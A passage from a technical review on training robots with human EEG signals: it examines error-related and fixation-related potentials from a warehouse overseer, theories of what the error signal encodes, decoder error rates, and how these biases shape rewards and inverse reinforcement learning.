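A warehouse can't run its robots at one command every 1.5 s, but an engineer could group the commands into manoeuvres and assign credit to those. If the turn into the aisle takes 2 s and the mark falls in the middle of it, the turn gets 95% of the credit at a spread of 500 ms. Manoeuvres are probably also closer to what the overseer reacts to, since she sees a turn and not ten motor commands. But the record can't show which part of the turn alarmed her, so a turn into the wrong aisle would look the same in the record as a turn into the right aisle that clipped a shelf.

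Grouping doesn't help when two different things go wrong at nearly the same time. Suppose one robot turns, a second robot drops a carton 300 ms later, and the corrected mark falls exactly on the turn. With a spread of 500 ms, the turn gets 55% of the credit and the carton 45%. If the carton had fallen one second after the turn, the turn would get 88%. When two robots err at the same moment, timing can't separate them. Two reactions within a second would also overlap in the EEG, and a decoder trained on isolated errors might produce one mark for both, or none.

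### Fixation-related potentials

Knowing where the overseer was looking could help separate events that happen at the same time. People move their eyes about 120 to 240 times a minute, according to *Brain responses vary in duration*, and the pauses between movements, when the gaze rests on one spot, are called fixations. A fixation-related potential is the EEG response that follows the start of a fixation. *Toward FRP-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Finke, Essig and colleagues, 2016) notes that this response can be measured while people look around freely and that a classifier can classify it from a single trial.

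*Classification of Eye Fixation Related Potentials for Variable Stimulus Saliency* (Wenzel, Golenia and Blankertz, 2016) shows how eye tracking can tie the EEG to an object. Sixteen people counted the targets among 24 items on a screen. An eye tracker found the first fixation on each item, and the software extracted the 800 ms of EEG that followed. An item counted as fixated if the gaze fell within 2 degrees of its centre and no other item was closer. For an overseer standing 10 m from a robot, 2 degrees is about 35 cm, so the same rule could hardly distinguish the robot from the carton on its back. Identifying the object is harder still if the overseer moves around. *What Are You Looking at?* (2019) describes how, with eye-tracking glasses, the centre of a fixation can fall outside the box that software draws around an object even though the wearer is looking at it.

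Sharma, Martínez Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Target and Non-Target Fixations with EEG and Eye Tracking*, tested the method in more realistic scenes. They asked 36 people to find a tool in pictures of workshops, which contained 250 objects on average, or an icon on a computer desktop. A classifier distinguished the first fixation on the target from the fixations before it with 83.6% accuracy for people it hadn't trained on, where chance was 50%. The number of objects in the scene made little difference to its accuracy.

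The EEG accounts for only part of this result. People look longer at what they are searching for, and fixation duration alone gave 70.8%. Participants also had to click on the target with a mouse after finding it, so some of the EEG difference could reflect preparation for that movement.

The 83.6% also comes from a test set with equal numbers of target and non-target fixations. If one fixation in 20 landed on the target, and the classifier was equally accurate on both kinds, only about 21% of the fixations it flagged would be correct.

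Sharma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Brouwer and colleagues that was closer to supervision. Twenty-one people monitored 15 systems on a screen, each shown as a row of symbols that sometimes changed to show whether the system was working or had failed. A classifier identified the relevant fixations with 65% accuracy. Sharma and colleagues got only 56.9% when they applied that approach to their own data, but their eye tracker took 60 readings a second, too few to time eye movements as precisely as the method requires.

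These classifiers detect when a person looks at the object they were searching for. An earlier study that Sharma and colleagues cite found that the main difference between target and non-target fixations resembles the P300, which isn't specific to errors. An overseer who spots a missing pallet might produce the same response as one who spots a wrong turn. Fixation-related potentials could therefore help show which object mattered to her, but evidence that she thought something was wrong would still have to come from the error potential.

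One way to combine them is to apply the credit formula to fixations and add up the shares for each object. At a spread of 500 ms, a single 300 ms glance gets at most about 24% of the credit, but an object that the overseer watched continuously for two seconds can get 95%. This works well if she was already watching the robot.

Attributing a reaction to whatever the overseer was looking at when it began works badly if she noticed the robot's turn out of the corner of her eye. In Wenzel and colleagues' mixed condition, half of the targets were recognisable before the eye reached them, so the brain's response could begin before the fixation did. Their classifier still identified targets in that condition, which suggests that it can tolerate some variation in timing. But if the overseer was reading a tablet when the robot turned, her reaction may have begun while she was still looking at the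 tablet, and the method would attribute it to the tablet. An engineer could reduce this error by also giving some credit to whatever she looked at next.

Interfaces that use gaze for control can require much more certainty about which object the user means. In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026), the user selects an object by looking at it for three seconds, then chooses through EEG what the robot should do with it. The user has five seconds to reverse the choice by looking away. An overseer who is only watching a robot won't hold her gaze on it to help the software.

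### Separating the responses to successive fixations

The brain's response to one fixation is still under way when the next begins, because the fixations are only 250 to 500 ms apart. Researchers can separate the two by treating the EEG as a sum of overlapping responses:

$$y(t) = \sum_j \beta_{k(j)}(t - t_j) + \varepsilon(t)$$

Here $t_j$ is the start of fixation $j$, $k(j)$ is the kind of object it landed on, $\beta_k$ is the typical response to that kind of object, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else in the signal. Software estimates all the $\beta_k$ together by regression. Unlike the model of skin conductance described earlier, this one doesn't assume the shape of the response.

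The regression can separate overlapping brain responses only if the gaps between fixations vary. If every fixation lasted exactly 300 ms, the voltage 500 ms after one fixation began would always include the response 200 ms into the next, and no amount of data could separate them. If some gaps are 250 ms and others 400 ms, the mixture changes and the regression can solve for both parts. *Brain responses vary in duration* models overlap and fixation duration together, using recordings of people who freely explored 171 natural scenes for six seconds each. At two to four eye movements a second, that comes to roughly 2,000 to 4,000 fixations per person.

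Overlap is only one complication. In *Isolating Discriminant Neural Activity in the Presence of Eye Movements*, Touryan, Lawhern and colleagues (2017) describe the fixation-related potential as a mixture of responses to what the eye sees, responses that depend on the person's goal, electrical interference from the eye movement, and unrelated brain activity, and they found little consensus at the time on how to separate these. The regression also recovers only typical responses. Software can subtract the typical response to the previous fixation from the EEG of a single glance, but the background noise remains.

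## Does the signal say why the overseer reacted?

The signal gives only a rough idea of why the overseer reacted. An error-related potential shows that something departed from what the overseer expected, but the brain responds similarly to surprises that are not mistakes. Decoders can sort reactions into a few categories that researchers chose beforehand, and a large collection of marks can reveal a general preference, such as keeping well clear of the shelves. Neither method could reveal that the overseer reacted because a colleague had closed aisle 6 by radio.

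### Rival accounts of the error-related potential

Researchers trace much of the ErrP to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, but they disagree about what makes it respond. Holroyd and Coles proposed in 2002 that the negative wave belongs to a learning signal. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse. In this theory, dopamine holds back neurons in the anterior cingulate, so a drop in dopamine releases them and the negative wave appears on the scalp. The size of the wave depends on the prediction error

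$$\delta = r - V$$

where $r$ is the value of the outcome and $V$ is the value that the person expected. The further $\delta$ falls below zero, the larger the wave.

The conflict-monitoring account attributes the wave to competition between responses. A simple measure of conflict is the product of the two responses' activations, which is zero if either is inactive. After a slip in a fast choice task, the urge to give the correct response keeps growing while the wrong one is still active, so conflict peaks just after the press. *Deconstructing the functional significance of the error-related negativity* (Kieffaber, Osborne and colleagues, 2023) reports that when people moved a cursor the wrong way, the timing of both the negativity and the later positivity closely followed the moment when they cancelled the movement. This is at least compatible with the conflict account. An overseer has no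 wrong movement to cancel, but she may be torn between pressing the stop button and waiting. If conflict drives the response, the timing of her signal might reflect when she hesitated rather than when the robot turned.

Other researchers see the ErrP as a general response to surprise. Notebaert and colleagues argued in 2009 that errors attract attention because they are rare, much as other unexpected events do (cited in Wessel, Danielmeier and colleagues, 2012, *Surprise and Error*). Alexander and Brown (2011) turned a similar idea into a computational account in *Medial prefrontal cortex as an action-outcome predictor*. In their account, the medial prefrontal cortex compares each outcome with how likely it was. Outcomes that are better than expected count as much as those that are worse, so the response depends on the size of $\delta$ and not on its sign.

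These accounts often predict the same thing. Suppose the overseer values a correct turn at 1 and a wrong turn at 0. If she thinks the robot has a 95% chance of turning correctly, $V$ is 0.95.

| Chance she gives to a correct turn | What the robot does | $\delta$ | Negative wave if it signals learning | Response if it signals surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Turns wrongly | −0.95 | Large | Large |
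| 95% | Turns correctly | +0.05 | None | Almost none |
| 20% | Turns wrongly | −0.20 | Small | Small |
| 20% | Turns correctly | +0.80 | None | Large |

Only a correct turn that she didn't expect distinguishes the learning account from the surprise account. Ordinary robot experiments almost never include one, because the robot is usually right and people expect it to be.

### Experiments that separate errors from surprises

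Oliveira (2005), in *Electrophysiological correlates of performance monitoring and error detection*, asked people to time an action, estimate how well they had done, and then look at feedback. The negative wave that normally follows bad feedback also appeared after good feedback when it contradicted the person's own estimate. Asking for an estimate might have changed the response, so a further experiment dropped that step and sometimes told people they had been correct when they had made an error. The wave appeared again. Both results suggest that the wave is a response to surprise.

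Wessel and colleagues compared errors with surprises unrelated to performance. Nineteen people pressed one of two buttons according to the middle letter in a row of five. A triangle appeared 10 ms after each press, whether or not the press was right. On some correct trials, the software replaced the triangle with a picture of an everyday object, without warning. It matched the number of pictures to each person's number of errors, about one trial in eight, so that the two events were equally rare.

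The researchers identified the EEG sources of the early negativity after errors, then measured how much those sources contributed to the brain's response to the pictures. The sources accounted for nearly half of that response (46% of the wave, or 49% of the difference between pictures and triangles). People also slowed down by about the same amount after a picture as after an error. In a brain scanner, the anterior cingulate area responded to both events but more strongly to errors. Surprise therefore explains a good part of the response to an error, though apparently not all of it. Conflict can't easily explain the overlap, since the pictures came after a correct press and required no response.

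The evidence from rewards and punishments is less consistent. Talmi, Atkinson and El-Deredy (2013), in *The Feedback-Related Negativity Signals Salience Prediction Errors, Not Reward Prediction Errors*, used physical pain as the outcome. The feedback negativity was larger when expected pain failed to arrive, even though that was good news. Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects "more or less" prediction error*, found that the wave was also more negative when either a gain or a loss failed to arrive. In both studies, the wave seemed to follow whether people got less of something than they expected. This contradicts the learning account, but it doesn't fit pure surprise either, because an unexpected shock is as surprising as an unexpected reprieve. Heydari and Holroyd later ran a similar test in a virtual maze and found that the signal did separate good outcomes from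 bad ones.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure the wave. *The impact of emotional feedback in learning easy and difficult tasks* (2025) notes that the average voltage in the relevant window tends to reflect whether feedback was good or bad, while the drop from the preceding peak tends to reflect how unexpected it was. But *Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement* measured the drop from the peak and found that it differed strongly between "wrong" and "correct" feedback, with a smaller effect of expectation. *Action or Stimulus* (2026) still describes the exact nature of the wave as unclear.

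Hoy and colleagues' analysis of single trials of a timing task could reconcile some of these findings. They concluded that no single wave distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Losses produced a response at the front of the head, wins produced a slower one further back, and both grew with the size of the surprise. When the two responses overlap in an average, they look like one signal that rises for good outcomes and falls for bad ones. If the same holds for someone watching a robot, a decoder that uses electrodes across the whole head might separate pleasant surprises from unpleasant ones. But Hoy and colleagues studied people's reactions to their own results, and an overseer may care much less about a robot's successes.

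Two studies of observers come closer to the overseer's situation. In *Surprisingly correct*, Schiffer, Krause and Schubotz (2014) found in a brain-scanner study that other people's unexpectedly correct actions activated the same frontal area as unexpectedly incorrect ones. In *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020) discuss EEG evidence from a task in which observers expect a person to make a mistake because that person holds a false belief. When the person responds correctly, the observers' EEG shows a large negative wave. Albrecht and Bellebaum point out another possible explanation, which is that the observers may be reacting to an error, since a response that is correct by accident is an error from the point of view of the person who made it.

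A warehouse robot with an outdated map is much like the person with the false belief. If the overseer expects it to enter aisle 6 by mistake but it happens to take another route, her brain may respond more strongly than if it had entered the aisle.

The decoders described so far may also be partly detecting surprise. Mistakes were rarer than correct actions in most of the robot experiments, so a decoder trained to tell the two apart could succeed by separating rare events from common ones, with the same accuracy in the laboratory. An engineer could check by adding rare but sensible actions to the calibration, such as an unusual detour that avoids a queue, and labelling them as correct. If the decoder marks the detours as often as the mistakes, it is detecting surprise. In a working hour with 12 mistakes and 12 such detours, half of the marks triggered by these events would then have nothing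 to do with disapproval.

### Mistakes that the overseer sees coming

Both the learning account and the surprise account predict a weak response to a mistake the overseer already expects, because an expected mistake produces little prediction error. Oliveira's results fit this prediction, since the wave depended on a mismatch between the feedback and what people thought they had done.

The response doesn't necessarily disappear, because the overseer still had to find out at some point that the mistake was coming. It may simply come earlier, as it did with the collisions in Spüler and Niethammer's video game. What matters is how suddenly the overseer finds out. If her expectation of a correct turn falls from $V_0$ to $V_n$ in several steps, the prediction errors at those steps always add up to the same total:

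$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(V_k - V_{k-1}) = V_n - V_0$$

If a robot swerves without warning, the overseer's expectation falls from 0.95 to 0 at once, which evokes one large response. If the robot edges towards the wrong aisle, her expectation might fall in four equal steps of about 0.24. A decoder that detects 90% of the large responses, with a false positive rate of 10%, would detect only about 26% of responses a quarter of the size, assuming its noise is normally distributed and its score rises in proportion to the response. This may be another reason, besides the difficulty of aligning the trials, why gradual errors leave no clear pattern in the average EEG.

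A hidden cue can make a mistake easier to foresee. An overseer who has heard the radio message about aisle 6 may expect the robot to go wrong before it has moved, and the turn may barely register in her EEG. Her strongest reaction could come when she hears the message, and a mark at that moment would be assigned to whatever the robot was doing, perhaps driving along a corridor without any fault. The volunteers in Kim and colleagues' gesture experiment also had private knowledge of the correct movement, but they couldn't predict when the arm would err, so each error still surprised them. The overseer is most like them if she has forgotten about the closure or assumes that someone has updated the map.

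### Telling one type of error from another

The shape of the response carries some information about what went wrong. Spüler and Niethammer classified single EEG traces from their video game as steering faults or collisions. They used equal numbers of each, so chance was 50%, and average accuracy was between 70.6 and 75.5% depending on the features. With the best combination of features, accuracy for individual players ranged from 67.7 to 85.4%.

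The researchers checked whether the classifier could be relying on movement. Eye movements alone gave 56.4% and the player's thumbstick position gave 55.3%, so neither explains most of the result. The researchers suggest that the software use the distinction to choose a remedy, adjusting how it interprets the player's commands after a steering fault and correcting the outcome after a collision.

Some of the 75% probably comes from timing. The software cut each epoch at the moment of the fault or collision, and players could see collisions coming but not faults. The positive peak came 268 ms after a collision, about 100 ms earlier than after a steering fault. A classifier could therefore succeed partly by telling foreseen errors from unforeseen ones. In the warehouse, where no log entry marks the start of the event, an engineer would have to cut the epoch around the reaction, which would shrink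 the timing difference. The response to a collision also lasted longer and contained slower waves, so some of the distinction might survive.

Two kinds of error can produce different signals on average and still be hard for a classifier to tell apart in single trials. In the joystick experiment that Müller-Putz and colleagues describe, the cursor jittered in half of the trials, which partly masked the moment when people lost control of it. Errors in the jittery trials produced smaller and later peaks on average. But a classifier identified the kind of error correctly only about 60% of the time, which the researchers counted as chance level.

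Even the 75.5% conveys little about a cause. If the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds of error, each answer provides

$$1 + 0.755\log_2 0.755 + 0.245\log_2 0.245 \approx 0.2 \text{ bits}$$

of information. Identifying one closed aisle out of 20 takes about 4.3 bits, or more than 20 times as much.

The larger limitation is that a classifier can choose only from categories the experimenter fixed beforehand. Its probabilities for those categories add up to 100%, so it will assign every reaction to one of them, including reactions with a different cause. A decoder trained on steering faults and collisions would label the overseer's alarm about aisle 6 as one or the other. An engineer could add "closed aisle" as a category, but would first have to record many examples of people reacting to closed aisles. There is also no particular reason to expect the response to a closed aisle to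 differ from the response to a spill on the floor, because in both cases the agent has turned into the wrong place.

### Reading the size of an error

Spüler and Niethammer could not tell from the signal how severe an error was. Classifiers trained to distinguish steering faults of 45, 90 and 180 degrees scored between 47.1 and 50.5%, no better than guessing. The average responses to the three angles didn't differ significantly either.

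Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues (2023) did find an effect of error size in *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds*. Sixteen people steered a cursor to a target with a joystick, and in 30% of trials the software rotated the cursor's direction partway through. The rotation was 20, 40 or 60 degrees in the first two sessions and ranged from 3 to 60 degrees in steps of 3 in the third. Larger rotations produced larger and earlier peaks in the EEG signal.

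The decoder was trained only to recognise errors, with no information about their size, but its output rose with the rotation. In the third session, the average probability it gave to an error rose from about 0.21 with no rotation to 0.86 at 60 degrees. Almost all of the increase came before 30 degrees.

That plateau is the most likely reason for the disagreement between the studies. Spüler and Niethammer's smallest angle was 45 degrees, so all three of their angles lay in the range where Iwane and colleagues found little further change. Spüler and Niethammer suspected that players had perceived the three angles as equally severe, and proposed testing 15, 30 and 45 degrees. Their game was also more demanding, and the classifier could tell a steering fault from normal play only about 65% of the time, which made it hard to grade the faults by severity. In addition, the curve from Iwane and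 colleagues averages over trials and people, while the classifiers in the video game had to judge one trial at a time.

Iwane and colleagues trained their decoders on a first session and applied them to a second, on average 46 days later. The share of errors the decoders marked in the second session shows how an error's size affects whether it gets marked.

| Rotation | Marked when the decoder had the time of the error | Marked when it scanned continuously |
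|---|---|---|
| None (false marks) | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| 20° | 62.3% | 35.4% |
| 40° | 87.6% | 60.4% |
| 60° | 93.6% | 71.5% |

With the first kind of decoder, a person who saw only whether a mark appeared would guess correctly about 66% of the time whether an error was 60 or 20 degrees, and 53% of the time whether it was 60 or 40. The decoder's probability holds more information than a yes-or-no mark, but an intermediate value could come from a small error, a large error in a noisy stretch of EEG, or no error at all. The table also implies that a reaction record will contain too few small errors, because the decoder misses most of them when it scans.

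The response reflected what each person noticed as well as what the cursor did. On average, people said they might have seen a rotation once it reached about 8 degrees and were sure once it reached about 12. The researchers used the decoder's output to estimate the angle at which each person would notice half of the rotations. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the thresholds from people's own answers, where 1 would mean that both put people in the same order. The response peaked later and less strongly when people were unsure.

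Larger rotations also made people move the joystick faster to correct them, so hand movement could explain some of the pattern. It doesn't seem to explain all of it, because the relationship held in a control experiment with a playback condition, and Iwane and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who only watched errors in virtual reality showed larger responses to larger errors. A change in the gamma rhythm (60 to 90 Hz) also grew with the rotation, but it didn't appear in the control experiment. The researchers link this change to people having to adjust their own steering, so an overseer probably wouldn't produce it.

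The experiment varied the size of the rotation, and so how far the cursor strayed, but not how serious the consequences of the error would be. A wrong turn into an empty aisle may look identical to a wrong turn into one where people are working, but the overseer would consider the second far worse.

### Inferring a preference from many marks

Many reactions together can reveal more about an overseer's reasons than any one of them. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals that would explain a person's behaviour or reactions. Batzianoulis and colleagues combined it with ErrPs in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (2021). Iwane and colleagues single out this study as an exception among experiments that used abrupt or artificially timed errors.

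The method needs a list of features $\varphi$ that describe each action, such as the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest shelf. It assumes that the person values an action at $\theta \cdot \varphi$, a weighted sum of those features, and reacts more often to actions of low value. With marks from a decoder, one possible model is

$$P(\text{mark}) = f + (t - f)\,\sigma(b - \theta\cdot\varphi)$$

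where $t$ and $f$ are the decoder's true and false positive rates, $b$ is a constant that sets how easily the person reacts, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Software then searches for the weights $\theta$ that make the observed pattern of marks, including the actions without one, as probable as possible.

Suppose the overseer dislikes the robot passing close to shelves. She reacts to 60% of passes within 30 cm and to 5% of more distant ones. The decoder has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%.

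| | Within 30 cm | Wider |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 50 | 50 |
| True marks | 27 | 2.25 |
| False marks | 2 | 4.75 |
| All marks | 29 | 7 |

The close passes have a mark rate of 58%, and correcting for the decoder's errors gives $(0.58 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 60\%$, the rate at which she actually reacted. The correction doesn't require knowing which of the 36 marks are real. The robot could then learn to leave more room, even on routes where it has never received a mark. The next section covers using each mark directly as a reward instead.

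The calculation treats a reaction as disapproval. If the ErrP is partly a response to surprise, the method will penalize anything unusual, including sensible detours, and will underestimate the overseer's dislike of behavior she has grown used to. For example, if the robot always passes within 20 cm of the shelves, she will come to expect it and react less. The estimated weight on clearance will then fall, even though she still wants the robot to keep its distance.

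### Causes that are missing from the data

The method can assign weight only to features on the list. If the overseer reacts to closures, but the list contains only the aisle, the time and the clearance, no value of $\theta$ can represent her real reason for reacting. The weights the method learns from her reactions then depend on whether closures happen to correlate with a listed feature.

Say the robot turns into aisle 6 a hundred times in a month, and the aisle is closed on 20 of those occasions. The overseer reacts to 16 of the 20 and to none of the other 80. For simplicity, suppose the decoder is perfect and the method fits a straight line to the reactions. The weight it gives to the feature "aisle 6" is then

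$$\hat\theta = \theta_h\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\varphi, h)}{\operatorname{Var}(\varphi)} = 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$$

where $\varphi$ is 1 for a turn into aisle 6 and 0 otherwise, $h$ is 1 if that turn leads into a closed aisle, and $\theta_h$ is how often she reacts when it does. Here a positive weight means disapproval. The robot would learn that she mildly dislikes aisle 6. It would sometimes avoid the aisle when it was open, and if the detour were long enough, it would still drive in when the aisle was closed.

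A feature more closely correlated with the closures can mislead a method further. If 18 of the 20 closures fall among the robot's 30 afternoon turns into aisle 6, she will react to about 14 of those turns, or 48%. A method that can combine aisle and time will attribute her reactions to a strong objection to aisle 6 in the afternoon. That rule would predict most of her reactions correctly but for the wrong reason, and it would fail as soon as the restocking schedule changed.

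If closures instead move from aisle to aisle at random, no feature correlates with them and the weights stay near zero. Her reactions then look like noise or decoder errors, although a run of reactions that the features can't explain might alert an engineer that something is missing. More marks would bring the estimate for aisle 6 closer to 0.16 without correcting it, because the data contain nothing that distinguishes the 20 turns into a closed aisle from the other 80.

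## What happens when a learning agent is trained on these signals?

A robot can learn a few simple choices from live error potentials alone. In the clearest demonstrations, a robot arm had to learn what three or four hand gestures meant. Evidence from harder tasks is much weaker. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) and a follow-up four months later, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained a simulated arm to carry an object past obstacles, but both used EEG recorded earlier from people who had never seen that arm move.

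### From a reaction to a changed policy

Training on error potentials works as a loop. The agent chooses an action according to its policy, and the overseer watches the result. The decoder estimates the probability $p$ that the epoch of EEG that follows contains an ErrP. The software converts $p$ into a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with high rewards more likely.

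Researchers have converted the decoder's output into a reward in several ways:

| Study | Reward from the EEG | Other reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2017 | 1 without an ErrP, 0 with one | None |
| Kim and colleagues, 2020 | 1 without an ErrP, −0.25 with one | None |
| Xu and colleagues, 2020 | A penalty for each ErrP, or a reward learned from ErrPs in advance | Winning the game |
| Kim, Shin and Lee, July 2025 | $1-p$ | Success, minus a penalty for collisions |
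| The follow-up, November 2025 | $0.5-p$ | Success, minus a penalty for collisions |

In 2017, Kim and colleagues trained a robot using a contextual bandit, one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning. The robot observes a situation, takes one action and gets one reward, and its choice doesn't affect the next situation. Here the situation was a person's gesture, which a sensor recorded as the direction of the palm and how far the hand was closed. The robot had to learn whether each gesture called for moving left, right or forward.

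The algorithm gave every action a score and took the highest:

$$\hat\theta_a^{\top}x + \alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}A_a^{-1}x}$$

Here $x$ is the list of gesture features, and $\hat\theta_a$ holds the weights that best predict the past rewards of action $a$. The second term is a bonus for actions the robot has rarely tried with similar gestures. The matrix $A_a$ grows each time the robot tries action $a$, so the bonus shrinks. The researchers set $\alpha$, the strength of the bonus, to 2.

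In a simplified version with one gesture and one feature, an action that the robot has tried $n$ times, with $k$ rewards of 1, scores $k/(n+1) + 2/\sqrt{n+1}$. An untried action scores 2. After one try, the right action scores 1.91 and a wrong one scores 1.41, so once the robot has tried all three it goes back to the right one. It keeps choosing that action until the bonus, the second term, has shrunk enough for a wrong action to score higher, which takes 18 rewarded tries. But if the decoder misses the ErrP the first time the robot makes a wrong move, that move scores 1.91, the same as the right one.

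To guard against such misses, Kim and colleagues had the decoder judge two windows of EEG for each movement, 0.1 s apart, and gave a reward of 1 only if the decoder found no ErrP in either. The simulated robot made an average of 9.6 wrong movements out of 90, compared with about 60 if it had chosen at random. The real robot averaged 4.9 out of 60, compared with about 40 at random. The simulated robot made significantly fewer errors in the second half than in the first, but the real robot had too few trials for this comparison.

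Some of this success came from training the robot before each session. The researchers used three examples of each gesture, recorded from another person, and simulated feedback that was always correct. When they skipped this step with one person, the robot still learned.

The 2020 study by Kim and colleagues measured how much the head start helped. Eight people taught the robot three gestures and then, after about 30 trials, began using a fourth. With a few examples beforehand, the robot got about 13% of its movements wrong over the whole session. Without them it got 32% wrong, and with one person it failed to learn. Random choice among four movements would have been wrong 75% of the time, so the robot evidently learned a good deal from the error potentials. These are still the strongest results of their kind, because the people were reacting live to the robot as it learned.

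### What decoder errors do to the reward

Let $z$ be 1 if an action gets a mark and 0 if it doesn't. As before, $t$ and $f$ are the decoder's true and false positive rates. If an action is wrong with probability $q$, its average mark is

$$E[z] = f + (t-f)\,q$$

With a perfect decoder, a wrong action would average 1 and a correct one 0. With a real decoder, the averages are $t$ and $f$, so the difference shrinks to $t-f$. The live decoder that Lopes-Dias and colleagues tested in 2019 had rates of 0.70 and 0.132 per trial, a difference of 0.568.

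As long as $t$ is greater than $f$ and both are the same for every action, the action with the fewest errors still gets the fewest marks. An agent that learns only from marks, like the gesture robot, will therefore eventually settle on the right action, but it needs more tries because the average of a few marks is unreliable.

The shrinkage matters more when the software combines marks with another reward. Suppose an engineer wants the warehouse robot to take a detour that loses 7 points for lost time rather than make a wrong turn, and sets a penalty of 10 points per mark. The robot then loses an average of 7 points in marks for a wrong turn and 1.3 for a correct one. The difference is only 5.7 points, which is less than the 7 points it would lose for time on the detour, so it makes the wrong turn.

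The engineer can undo this by replacing $z$ with

$$\tilde z = \frac{z-f}{t-f}$$

When the decoder marks wrong actions at a rate of 0.70 and correct ones at a rate of 0.132, a mark counts as $0.868/0.568 = 1.53$ and the absence of a mark counts as $-0.132/0.568 = -0.23$. A wrong action now averages $0.70\times1.53 - 0.30\times0.23 = 1$, and a correct one averages $0.132\times1.53 - 0.868\times0.23 = 0$. A perfect decoder would give the same values, so the wrong turn is penalized on average 10 points more than a correct one, as intended.

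The correction removes the bias but not the noise. A single corrected mark has a standard deviation of about 0.8 for a wrong action and about 0.6 for a correct one. With a perfect decoder, the robot would need to try each action only once, but with these marks it would need to try each about nine times before the difference between the two actions' average marks was three times its standard error.

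The correction also needs the right values of $t$ and $f$, which change with the overseer's workload, boredom and movement. The next table shows what happens if the engineer uses $t = 0.70$ and $f = 0.132$ everywhere.

| Situation | Turns that are really wrong | Actual $t$ | Actual $f$ | Turns with a mark | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet corridor, overseer watching | 20% | 0.70 | 0.132 | 24.6% | 20% |
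| Loading bay, overseer busy with paperwork | 40% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 15% | 3% |
| Narrow passage, overseer leans over to see | 0% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 30% | 30% |

The robot would learn to prefer the loading bay, where it makes the most mistakes, and to avoid the passage, where it makes none. More training would only make it more certain of these estimates. To fix the problem, the engineer would have to measure $t$ and $f$ separately in each situation, which requires known errors in each one.

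### Does a better decoder make a better robot?

In the 2017 gesture simulation, robots trained with more accurate decoders tended to make fewer wrong movements. The two people with the most accurate decoders had a gap $t-f$ of 0.98, and their robots made 5 and 6 wrong movements. The robot trained by the person with the smallest gap, 0.68, made 19. Across all seven people, the correlation between the gap and the number of wrong movements works out at about −0.7. The relationship is loose, since one robot made only 6 wrong movements despite a gap of 0.73.

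Kim and colleagues concluded that missed errors did more damage than false marks. With the real robot, the share of errors that the decoder caught correlated at −0.90 with the number of wrong movements. But that correlation depends on two people whose decoders missed three errors each and whose robots made 6 and 7 wrong movements, while the others made 4 or 5. So few events can't show which kind of decoder error is worse, especially since $t-f$ depends equally on both.

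The 2020 study has more data, with 20 sessions that began with examples and 17 that didn't. Its strongest correlations between the decoder's performance and the robot's errors are between 0.87 and 0.97 in size. Most of these are misleading as evidence that learning depends on the decoder, because they use counts of the errors the decoder caught or missed. Those two counts add up to the robot's total errors, so a robot that makes more errors gives the decoder more to catch and more to miss, however good the decoder is.

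| Decoder measure | Correlation with robot errors, no examples beforehand | With examples beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors missed | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Number of errors caught | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Share of errors missed | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Share of correct movements with a false mark | 0.49 | 0.58 |

The last two rows are more informative than the second because they don't rise automatically with the number of errors. Taken at face value, the second row would mean that catching errors makes the robot worse. The last two rows suggest that missed errors matter a lot when the robot starts from nothing. When it starts with examples, false marks seem to matter more, perhaps because they disturb what it already does correctly.

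These correlations don't show the direction of causation. A person may come to expect mistakes from a robot that keeps making them, which would weaken the ErrP and make the decoder miss more. All 37 sessions also came from the same eight people, so the sessions aren't independent.

### A correct reaction can teach the wrong lesson

The gesture sensor misread a hand in about 6% of trials, and Kim and colleagues analyzed how this affected learning. If the sensor recorded a left gesture as right and the robot moved right, the decoder correctly detected an ErrP. The robot then received −0.25 for moving right in response to a "right" gesture, even though this was the correct response. If the robot had moved left, the person would have been satisfied, and the robot would have learned to move left in response to a "right" gesture. A decoder error could help in these trials by cancelling the sensor's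 mistake.

The closed aisle causes the same problem even when the sensors work. The robot's software attaches the penalty to what the robot could observe, so a direct reward misleads the robot in much the same way as the inverse reinforcement learning in the previous section.

The robot could average out misread gestures because they were rare and fairly random, but hidden cues may be common and systematic. If the overseer learns of most closures by radio, the events that provoke her strongest reactions will often be ones the robot can't tell apart from normal operation.

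### Learning a reward from a few watched games

The gesture robot got a reaction to everything it did, which becomes impractical when an agent needs thousands of steps to learn. Xu and colleagues dealt with this problem in their experiment with three grid games: moving a cursor along a line to a target, a simplified version of the Atari game *Eggomania*, and a maze that gave a reward only at the end.

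The first and most obvious method, called full access, subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward every time the decoder found an ErrP. This sped up learning, but a person had to watch every move. At one move every 1.5 s, a 15-minute session covers at most 600 moves.

For the second method, the software generated a set of example games before training, using a search procedure that balanced good play against variety. People watched these games once, and the decoder labelled every move. The researchers then fitted a function $Q(s,a)$, meant to reflect how good the person considered action $a$ in state $s$. They assumed that a person would choose actions with probability

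$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}}$$

and adjusted $Q$ so that moves without an ErrP became probable under this rule and moves with one became improbable. Because the rule deals in probabilities, a single wrong label shifts the estimate slightly and doesn't reverse it. The agent then received an extra reward for each move,

$$r_a(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

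where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts the future. The version in the paper also adds to $Q$ a term that depends only on the state, which smooths the reward without changing which policy is best.

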